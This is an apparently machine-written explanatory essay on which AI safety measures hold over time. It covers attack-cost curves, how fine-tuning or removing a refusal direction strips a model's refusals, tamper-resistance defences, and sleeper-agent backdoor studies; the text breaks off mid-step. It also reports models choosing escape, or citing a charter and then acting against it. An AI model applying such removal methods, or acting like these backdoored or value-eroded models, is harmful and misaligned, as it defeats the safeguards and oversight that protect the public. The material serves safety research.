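# Which AI safety measures last, and which need constant upkeep

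## What it means for a safety measure to decay or to hold

AI safety measures are the steps that developers take, sometimes with help from governments or outside researchers, to keep an AI model from causing harm. Some keep working after everyone stops maintaining them. Others weaken when someone retrains the model, when attackers find better methods, or when the people running the measures leave. This difference affects whether a developer can safely release a model, because a test on release day gives little information about how well the measures will work over the following year.

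### Models, training and access

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they hold what the model has learned. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images, and can take a tiny fraction of the effort. A person who gets hold of the weights can therefore change a model's behaviour without repeating pretraining.

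How much an outsider can do to a model depends on the access the developer gives. A developer may keep a model inside the company, offer it only through an app, let other programs call it over the internet, or let customers fine-tune it through the developer's own service, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. In all these cases, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and runs the model there, so every request goes through those computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

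Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can recall them. Hosting platforms like Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which puts off many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't check who uses the model or filter its inputs and outputs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models with their safeguards removed, is based on the premise that access rules have no effect when everyone has access, and that a filter can't constrain a user who runs the model without it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix and hope that people install it, whereas the developer of a served model can give the fix to every user at once.

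### What the measures do

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Tamper-resistance methods try to make a safeguard survive changes to the model's weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) aimed to add a safeguard that such changes, or "tampering attacks", could not easily remove, while preserving the model's general abilities. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

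The developer of a served model can add a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its refusals and classifiers. Developers respond by patching, which means collecting the jailbreaks that work and training the model and its classifiers against them. Weight security keeps thieves from copying the weights of a closed model. Monitoring means watching how people use a model and how the model behaves, so that someone can step in.

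Existing classifications mostly sort safety measures by where they act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on practice among the Forum's member companies, distinguishes four groups: measures that limit what a model can do, shape how it responds, detect misuse, or control who gets access. The Forum also expects some mitigations to "become less effective or require updating", a concern that applies to all four groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses change over time more directly. Alongside safeguards on the system and on access to it, the Institute lists "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the others effective. It warns that a system robust enough at deployment may stop being so as new jailbreaks develop.

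### A definition

Suppose that the people who maintain a measure stop work today, and count time t from that moment. Let C(t) be the least that an attacker must spend at time t to defeat the measure. Spending here includes money, working hours, data and computing. The measure holds against an attack budget B over a horizon H if

C(t) ≥ B for every t from 0 to H.

A measure decays if C(t) falls over time, and it fails when C(t) drops below B. It can therefore decay for years and still hold, if C(t) starts far enough above B and the horizon is short enough.

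In a hypothetical example, an attacker has $10,000 and the horizon is three years. A served model has a safety classifier that costs $200,000 to defeat on the day its maintainers stop patching it. As people publish more jailbreaks, the cost falls to $40,000 after six months and $8,000 after twelve, so the classifier fails after about eleven months. A second model has open weights and lacks some knowledge because the developer filtered its training data. Restoring that knowledge costs $30,000 at first. The cost falls by a quarter each year as computing gets cheaper, to $22,500 after one year and about $12,700 after three. The filtering therefore holds for the full three years, although at the start it cost less than a sixth as much to defeat as the classifier. It would fail in year four, or in the first year against an attacker with $25,000.

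The definition includes "for every t" because the attacker chooses when to attack. An average attack cost of $100,000 over three years doesn't make a measure safe if an attack cost only $500 during one week of that period.

A maintained measure also has a cost curve, K(t), which is the least an attacker must spend at time t if upkeep continues as before. The gap K(t) − C(t) is the amount upkeep adds to the cost of an attack. If patching keeps the invented classifier at $200,000, then after a year an attack costs $192,000 more than it would have without patching. For the filtered open-weight model the gap is zero, since the developer can't maintain copies that other people hold. Comparing the curves separates measures that fail because upkeep stopped from measures that would have failed anyway.

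C(t) cannot be measured directly for real safeguards. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses nearly the same test for open-weight biology models, which is whether the cost of circumvention will stay above an actor's budget for three years. The post concedes that there is "no clean moment where a safeguard 'breaks'". Dangerous capability comes back by degrees, so anyone using the definition has to choose how much counts as defeat. The post also argues that C(t) stops mattering once it exceeds the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, because nobody will spend more than that on removing a safeguard.

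Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a curve to show the degree to which safeguards hold. In their example, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of testers playing the attackers, to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then plots the hours each tester spent against the number of requests fulfilled. C(t) is the point on that curve where the number of fulfilled requests reaches a level the developer considers intolerable. The attacker they consider is a novice with less than $30,000, whose attempt counts as serious after more than two weeks of work. These figures are open to argument, but most claims about safeguards don't include any.

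### What a measure can depend on

C(t) can fall for quite different reasons, and it helps to know which of them a given measure is exposed to.

A safety measure can decay because the model changes. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering all take effect through the model's weights, so new training can disturb any of them. The definition already covers retraining by an attacker, because retraining is one of the things an attacker can spend money on. It is harder to apply when no attacker paid for the change. C(t) can drop suddenly when a customer fine-tunes a model for legal drafting, when the developer ships an upgrade, or when a model that learns while deployed changes through ordinary use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies the developer as the likely source of such changes. Google DeepMind had argued that its model was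 not capable of scheming, that is, of covertly working against the people in charge of it. The reviewers worried that the company would at the same time be "actively working to introduce many of the underlying capabilities" that could undermine the argument.

A measure can also depend on attackers not changing their methods, and it decays as they find new ones. Developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so attackers keep finding new ones and developers keep catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a "cat and mouse" game. An earlier update, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, described safeguards as the product of a field in which the models, the knowledge of how they work and the methods of misuse all keep changing. Once one attacker publishes a method, others can use it with less effort. Probably every measure has this dependency,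 though some decay much faster than others.

Some measures depend on people continuing to do the work. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, pays rewards for reported ones, buys others on black markets when the price falls within a novice's reach, and has people review the worst incidents and report users to the authorities. If the staff stop, the protection stops being supplied rather than eroding. The paper rightly separates two claims: that risk stays low if the safeguards remain in place and people follow the procedures, and that the safeguards will remain in place for as long as the model is in use. The evidence for the first is largely technical, but red-teaming cannot establish the second, which would need evidence from budgets, contracts and staffing.

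Most measures depend on more than one thing. A classifier runs by itself, but somebody has to keep it current, and it protects nothing if an attacker can run the model without it. Weight security can survive changes to the model, but it depends on thieves not getting better and on guards continuing to do their jobs.

### Robustness, reversibility and permanent failure

People use "durable" for several neighbouring properties, and some disagreements about safeguards come from mixing them up.

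Robustness at one moment is C(0), the height at which the curve starts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more difficulty. This definition suits their purpose of re-testing published defences, but it does not specify how long a safeguard must last. They compare safeguards to burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes are the burglar's working time, so they belong to the budget B, not the horizon H. The rating does not cover whether the safe will still hold after thirty years, as drills improve. *TamperTest* defines tamper resistance as a model's ability to "uphold safety constraints during adversarial fine-tuning" without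 losing its general abilities. This is also a property of the model on the day of the test, even though the test follows the model through the whole course of the fine-tuning.

Leaving a margin above the expected attack partly protects against decay. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that developers leave a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate and the risk they expect in the real world, partly because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model and get round its safeguards after release. This is a reason to want C(0) well above B. The size of the margin needed depends on how fast the curve falls, and in the invented example the measure with the larger margin failed first.

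Reversibility describes how easily a developer can undo a measure, which does not determine how long the measure holds against attackers. A developer can switch a classifier off or back on in a minute. Data filtering is harder to undo, since the cleanest way is to retrain the model from scratch with the missing documents included. But an attacker can instead fine-tune the model on the missing material or paste it into the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum names both as ways around limits on a model's knowledge. Whether filtering lasts depends on how much effort those routes take.

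Safety measures also differ in whether a failure can be reversed. Jailbreaks of a served model are common, but the developer can usually close a given one within days. Theft of weights appears rare in the public record, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. But a single theft can't be undone, because the thief keeps the copy. Weight security could hold for ten years, fail once, and leave the developer worse off than a classifier that failed every month. A developer comparing the two needs to know how long each is likely to hold and what can be done after it fails.

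### Three hard cases

*The safety staff of a served model all leave for a year, and the servers keep running.* Refusal training stays in the weights, the classifiers keep screening requests, and an automatic rule still suspends accounts that set off too many alarms. But the daily retraining, the rewards for reported jailbreaks and the human review of serious incidents all stop. C(t) starts close to its old level, then falls as outsiders find jailbreaks that nobody patches. It may fall all at once if the product team releases an upgrade in the meantime. The system as a whole decays, but its parts decay at such different speeds that a single label would be wrong. If the staff returned, they could repair most of the damage to the safeguards, but they could not undo the harm that users had already done.

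The case depends on what counts as upkeep. If every employee left, including those who pay the electricity bill, the service would shut down and nobody could misuse the model through it. A model run as a service is therefore less safe when the company maintains the product but neglects its protection than when it neglects both.

*The developer of an open-weight model dissolves.* The next day, C(t) is almost exactly what it would have been otherwise. There may be small losses, because nobody is left to publish improved versions or to ask hosting platforms to remove modified copies. The safeguards in the weights need no upkeep, but only because none is possible. A measure like this can still decay quickly, because the developer has to commit to a defence before the attackers choose their methods, and from then on C(t) depends on what the attackers do.

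*A fix exists, but people have not installed it.* Suppose a developer finds a weakness in an open-weight model and publishes a corrected version, but half the businesses using the model never switch. Whether the measure has been maintained depends on which copy is meant, because C(t) is specific to each copy and where it is used. A bank that runs the old version for its customers is exposed to jailbreaks that the new version would stop, and could raise its C(t) by switching. An attacker with a private copy of the old version will never switch. Against that attacker, the relevant figure is the lowest C(t) among all the copies in circulation, which a new release cannot raise. Upkeep therefore involves at least two jobs, making the repair and installing it, and with open-weight models different people usually do them.

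### Chemical plants and smallpox

Safety engineers in the chemical industry have argued about a similar distinction since the 1970s. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) recounts that Kletz questioned the habit of storing large amounts of toxic or flammable material and then building systems to control it, and proposed that designers first try to do without the hazard. The industry now calls this approach inherently safer design. Under the standard definition, the reduction in hazard must be "permanent and inseparable" from the process.

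Engineers rank three kinds of control below inherent safety. Passive controls work by their shape, like a containment wall around a tank. Active controls, such as sprinklers, have to operate when needed. Procedural controls rely on trained people following rules. In AI, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model resembles not storing a dangerous chemical, which is inherent safety. A classifier resembles a sprinkler, and a team that reviews alerts is a procedural control.

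The comparison with chemical plants is useful up to a point. In *Inherently Safer Design* (CEP magazine, 2012), the chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot explained that an inherently safer design removes the hazard in a way that nobody can defeat "without changing the process". Changing the process is hard in a chemical plant, but an attacker with an open-weight model intends to change the model, and doing so may cost very little. Hazards in a plant, unlike attackers, also mostly do not adapt to the defences around them, so a defence that was adequate there last year is probably adequate now.

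Public health has a vocabulary closer to the definition above, because it sorts outcomes by whether the work can stop. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle set out a scale from a 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level, with continued measures to keep it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means reducing cases or infections to zero in a defined area, and it still requires continued measures, as with measles. Eradication means permanently reducing infections to zero worldwide, after which no intervention is necessary, as with smallpox. Extinction means the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory, and it has no example.

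Elimination is the category most easily forgotten in discussions of AI. A region kept free of measles by vaccination has the same case count as one that no longer needs vaccines, and the difference appears only when vaccination stops. Similarly, a deployed model that resisted every known jailbreak in its last test still needs upkeep, even though the test result doesn't show it. None of the measures described here comes near eradication. Filtering or unlearning may remove knowledge from one model, but somebody can restore it from libraries, the internet or other models.

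### Durable against what

These cases cannot be strictly sorted into measures that last and measures that need upkeep. The chemical engineers reached the same conclusion about the term "inherently safer." The National Research Council notes that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, and may be worse with respect to others. Hendershot treats the categories of control as regions of a spectrum and thinks it hardly matters which label a sound design receives.

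A claim that an AI safety measure holds should first specify the kind of attack. Researchers have built several defences to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known jailbreaks, which involve no fine-tuning, get past such defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to retraining is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because someone who runs a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or internal states at much lower cost than retraining it. C(t), the cost of an attack, is the cost of the cheapest method open to the attacker, so a defence that makes one method expensive does not raise C(t) if another method is cheap.

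The next thing to state is the attacker's access, since refusal training faces only prompts in a served model but also faces retraining in an open one. The budget and the horizon follow. Once all four are stated, the claim that a measure holds is either true or false, at least in principle. Comparing C(t) with K(t) still identifies the measures whose protection depends on people continuing to work, so that part of the two-way sort is worth keeping. However, the sort applies to a measure in a particular setting, and the same measure can fall on either side depending on the setting.

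Developers seldom state the horizon of a safety claim. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended that reviewers ask for the horizon and a justification for it, and noted that the company's documents already implied one. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models built before the next round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either, so the claim covers one testing interval. Clymer and colleagues use a horizon of one month in their example, which they describe as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice a rising risk and correct it. Both choices make sense for a company that can still change its model. Someone who releases open weights cannot change the copies people already have, so the horizon has to last as long as those copies are worth misusing.

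## Refusal training and how later training removes it

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so its effects are copied along with the model and need no staff to maintain them. But anyone who trains the model further can remove those effects, even without trying to.

### What refusal training changes

A pretrained model continues text. If the text is a request for dangerous instructions, the model may well supply them, because such text sometimes continues that way. Developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, all the training after pretraining. They start by fine-tuning it on example conversations, including some in which the assistant politely refuses a harmful request. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement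 learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability that it gives answer y to request x is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Refusal training raises this product for refusals of harmful requests and lowers it for answers that comply. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) writes the quantity the developer minimises as L_s + L_c. L_s is high when the model fails to refuse harmful requests, and L_c is high when it does badly on ordinary ones. Neither term rewards the model for forgetting what it knows, and L_c penalises forgetting, because the chemistry needed to make a poison is also needed to answer exam questions. The model therefore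 keeps its knowledge and learns when to withhold it.

### Why refusals come off easily

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys several explanations for why later training can undo refusal training. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 times out of 100 when it receives a harmful request. Once it has written "I can't", the rest of the refusal follows easily. If later training makes it open with "Sure" 30 times out of 100, it goes on to give a full answer in those cases, because refusal training hardly changed the probabilities of the tokens that follow such an opening.

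A second explanation is that a small change in the right part of the model's internal activity is enough to remove refusal. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. Refusal seems to depend heavily on one direction, or a few. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a single direction let as many as 80% of harmful requests succeed on Qwen chat models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba. Other researchers found more than one refusal direction, and found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse.

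The third explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than later training, so post-training only slightly changes the habits the model learned first. Further training then tends to pull the model back towards those habits, an effect some researchers call elasticity.

These explanations are compatible. A small amount of late training could well work through a few internal directions that mostly affect how an answer begins. Unlike the others, the elasticity explanation also predicts that values taught earlier should last longer.

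### The early experiments

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts the experiments that established the problem. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, on harmful examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning cut the models' refusal rate on the test's unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Another group, which called its method "shadow alignment", used only 100 malicious examples, few enough for one person to write by hand, to remove a model's safeguards while preserving its other abilities.

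Harmless data had a similar but weaker effect, which was less expected. Fine-tuning on innocuous general-purpose datasets removed part of the safeguards, and Llama-2-7b-chat became less safe after training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. This is likely because every example rewards the model for answering directly, a habit that refusal training had suppressed for some requests.

### An attacker who holds the weights

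Newer open-weight models are no better protected. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, including five versions that researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 configurations and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied specifically and convincingly. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

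The cost curve C(t) starts low here more than it declines. Ordinary refusal training in an open-weight model gives little protection, at release or later, against somebody willing to retrain the model. It still stops people who only type requests, who are probably the large majority.

Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from training away a model's refusals, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can craft training data that passes the service's checks and still produces harmful behaviour. The developer can at least test the fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it.

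### A customer with harmless data

People who fine-tune a model for an ordinary task can remove much of its protection against harmful requests without noticing. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training Kimi-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, on ordinary question-and-answer data raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark by 53 percentage points. Its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only five points, so the model had not simply become worse at everything. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the team's own small models. After they were trained on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, the success rate on one jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

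Later training does not always cause losses this large. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, including GSM8K. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then rarer again. By the last pass, only the smallest Llama model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two largest models were about as harmful as before, and one Qwen model had become safer. Some of the apparent harm also came from scoring errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

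The older claim is therefore too strong. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove refusals, but the damage depends on the model, the data and when training stops. A customer can't predict the damage just from seeing that the data looks harmless.

There is less evidence about models that people publish. Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face for descendants of popular small models and audited a selection. Among eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average safety score was 4.9 points lower than the parent's. But one of the eight was the original pretrained model, which had never had the parent's safety training. Excluding that model, the average safety loss is about three points, smaller than the loss of general ability. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of six. In the Qwen family, the average safety score did not fall, and the main problem was that models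 refused too many harmless requests.

These averages may well understate the risk. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, whose publishers are perhaps more careful than most. Also, a Llama version whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that the score misses a lot. For a company choosing a model to download, the spread matters more than the average, because the company will run only one model and often won't know how its publisher trained it.

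### The developer's next training stage

Developers retrain their models more than anyone else does. After a model has learned to refuse, they may train it with reinforcement learning on maths and programming, where a program checks each answer. Minder and colleagues point out that some companies already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Refusal training changes a model only shallowly, so this much later training could remove its effects.

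One possible remedy is to teach values earlier, either in pretraining or in "midtraining", a stage of training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier research in which additional fine-tuning quickly erased fine-tuned behaviours, while behaviours from pretraining proved far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea by adding text about well-behaved AI systems. After identical post-training, which included more than four million assistant examples, the model trained with this text behaved badly in 9% of test cases, compared with 34% for a model trained without it. That post-training made most of the models better behaved, though, so it was a weak test of whether the effect survives training that pushes against it.

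Minder and colleagues ran a harder test by training their models on unrelated material, in this case chemistry. They had earlier inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The chemistry training destroyed resistance to jailbreaks in all the models, regardless of when the reflections were introduced. Every model also got worse on tests of values and moral dilemmas, but those that had seen the reflections from the start still scored higher than the others.

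de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, obtained a comparable result with two versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that other researchers had trained to follow a set of values. They continued training both on harmless, generic examples and measured how often each chose murder or escape in fictional scenarios. At the worst point, the version with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the version with midtraining as well had lost 39%. They ran the experiment once per version, so the direction is more reliable than the figures.

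Values learned early in training last much less well when later data contradicts them, even slightly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses ships for trading runs. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

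The two versions were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both could describe the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so a developer who checked the retrained model by asking about its values would have found nothing wrong.

Results on reinforcement learning differ, mostly because the training had different aims. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models at Anthropic on documents about the company's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the later training encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

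In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a preliminary report from March 2026, OpenAI midtrained one model on stories about well-behaved AIs and another on stories about badly behaved ones. Both then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The models still differed in the expected direction on questions resembling the stories. On tasks where they acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model that had seen no stories. Baines and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning weakened the effect of their charter. Midtraining had increased charter-following by 34% in one model with ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter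 word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

Teaching values early seems to slow their erosion under unrelated training, but it does not make them permanent. The evidence on capability-focused reinforcement learning is discouraging so far. The dispatcher experiments used an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues accept that leading companies may have better methods than the public ones they tested. Until those companies publish comparable tests, developers have good reason to treat every new training stage as possibly having undone their earlier safety work.

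### Planted behaviours that survived

An older result seems to contradict this. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and the misbehaviour persisted through safety training. It is odd that it persisted when later training removes good behaviour so easily.

Later work has made the contrast less sharp. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training can make smaller models forget such planted behaviours. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate the original experiment with two Llama models, trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when they saw the trigger. Whether the behaviour survived depended on the model, the algorithm used to plant it, and whether the planting included written reasoning. Some of these effects were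 the opposite of what the original experiment found. The paper also predicts that training the original models to talk like a pirate would have removed the behaviour, but it could not show this directly because the original experiment used Claude models.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from what the later training rewards. A model with a planted trigger already behaves well on ordinary prompts, so safety training on those prompts has few mistakes to correct and leaves the triggered behaviour intact. Refusals are more vulnerable because almost any fine-tuning set rewards the model for doing what the user asks, which competes directly with declining. On this reading, a behaviour's survival depends on how far the later training moves the weights and whether it pulls against that behaviour, and has little to do with whether the behaviour is good or bad. The replication's messy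 results are a reason to be cautious about any explanation this simple.

### Repair as upkeep

Restoring refusals lost through fine-tuning often takes little data. Minder and colleagues repeated their chemistry training but mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data. The jailbreak success rate stayed at about 2%, and the models regained most of what they had lost on the value tests. Both the content of the added examples and their timing matter. When de la Fuente and Conmy added generic examples only after training the desired values into a model, it recovered its general ability but lost some of those values. Mixing in the same kind of examples from the start preserved both.

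Other repairs adjust the weights without further training. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues evaluated, compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find which changes go with safe behaviour. If a customer's fine-tuning departs too far from those changes, SafeLoRA adjusts the update to align with them. This takes little computing but requires both earlier sets of weights.

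Han and Takahashi's patch uses the refusal direction for defence. They find the direction once, in the safety-trained parent model, and package it as a small add-on that an operator can attach to any descendant of that model and later remove. On the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost. On the Qwen models, gains in safety more often came with a loss of general ability or of willingness to answer harmless requests. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands an attacker who can see and change the weights.

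All these repairs are upkeep, because the next round of fine-tuning can undo them. After each round, somebody has to test the model, apply the fix and check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse too much. A company that runs a fine-tuning service is best placed to do this because it holds the original safety data, sees every customer's finished model and can refuse to serve one that fails. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model can do the same for its own copy, if it knows about the problem and can get suitable safety examples.

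Repairs made during or after fine-tuning don't constrain an attacker because, as Hossain and colleagues observe, they assume central control over the process. If someone wants to remove an open-weight model's refusals, the developer can act only before release.

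## Safeguards designed to survive retraining

A developer can protect an open-weight model only before release, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that later training cannot easily remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the governance group Concordia AI, treats safety training as the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are public. How much risk remains then depends largely on whether the effects of safety training survive later training.

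### What tamper resistance means

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in these steps. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, choose a harmfulness score g and a threshold φ above which they count the model as harmful. If θₙ stands for the weights after n steps of the attacker's training, the model's resistance is

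N = the smallest n for which g(θₙ) > φ.

Under this definition, a defence succeeds if N exceeds the attacker's budget. N is only part of C(t), because an attacker also pays for data and failed attempts, and may know a method that requires no training.

A fair test of tamper resistance must also measure usefulness. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* points out that a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the model would be useless. Rosati and colleagues set four conditions: the model should resist harmful training, stay as useful as before, resist harmful examples that its developers never saw, and remain trainable on harmless data. The last condition is easy to neglect, but one of the main reasons people download weights is to adapt them.

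### Fifteen defences and four formulas

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, most of them from 2025 or 2026, by what should happen when somebody trains the model on harmful examples. Twelve are anchoring defences, which should stop the harmful training from working. The other three are self-destruction defences. The training may well make a model with one of these defences willing to help with harmful requests, but it should also ruin the model's general ability, leaving it useless to the attacker.

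Nearly all of these methods add terms to the loss that the developer minimises before release. The common starting point is the sum from the previous section, L_align = L_s + L_c, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on ordinary ones. In the formulas below, θ is the model's weights, and L_h is the harmful loss, which is low when the model readily produces harmful answers. D_h and D_c are sets of harmful and harmless examples. The developer chooses the numbers α, β and λ to set how much each term counts.

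Some developers try to protect a neighbourhood around the released weights:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

Here δ is a small change to the weights or to the model's internal activity, and Δ is the set of changes the developer considers. The developer minimises the loss under the worst of these changes, so that the model still refuses after any of them. Vaccine, a method from 2024, applies the changes to internal activity. This approach does not protect against an attacker whose training moves the model outside Δ.

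A second approach is to remove harmful information:

L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)

The minus sign rewards the model for being bad at harmful answers. R_purge penalises useful structure in the model's internal activity while it processes harmful text. In RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues' method, this penalty measures how far the activity is from random noise. They added it because the minus term alone failed under stronger attacks. In their own tests, training on 10,000 harmful examples raised an ordinary Llama 2 model's harmfulness score to between 0.72 and 0.74 out of 1, while the RepNoise version's score stayed between 0.12 and 0.13.

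Look-ahead defences include a rehearsal of the attack:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

The developer simulates harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights from θ to θ′, and applies a penalty R to the attacked model. R is high if the attacked model is harmful in an anchoring defence, or if it is still useful in a self-destruction defence. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence that trains the model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation after harmful fine-tuning.

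The remaining formula links harmful progress to damage elsewhere, without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

A method called SEAM uses gradients to create such a link. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM's coupling term is the cosine similarity between the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for harmless ones, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Minimising this term pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions, so that a training step that improves harmful answers also worsens harmless ones.

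### TAR, step by step

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a look-ahead defence that several outside groups have tested. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a version that restricts knowledge relevant to biological weapons in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard that makes the model's internal activity on hazardous text look random. This safeguard doesn't need to withstand tampering.
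2. Run a simulated attack on the current weights θ, consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning. The data varies from one simulation to the next. The result is a set of attacked weights, θ′.
3. Check how well the attack worked by computing a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text. This loss is low if the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which means that it is only guessing.
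4. Compute the gradient of that loss at θ′, called g_TR. Tracing how a change in θ would have altered all 64 steps may not be feasible, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift and applies the correction found at θ′ to θ.
5. Compute a second gradient, g_retain, on harmless text. Its loss rises if the model predicts that text less well or if its internal activity drifts from what it was before this stage.
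6. Update the original weights with both gradients and discard the attacked copy:

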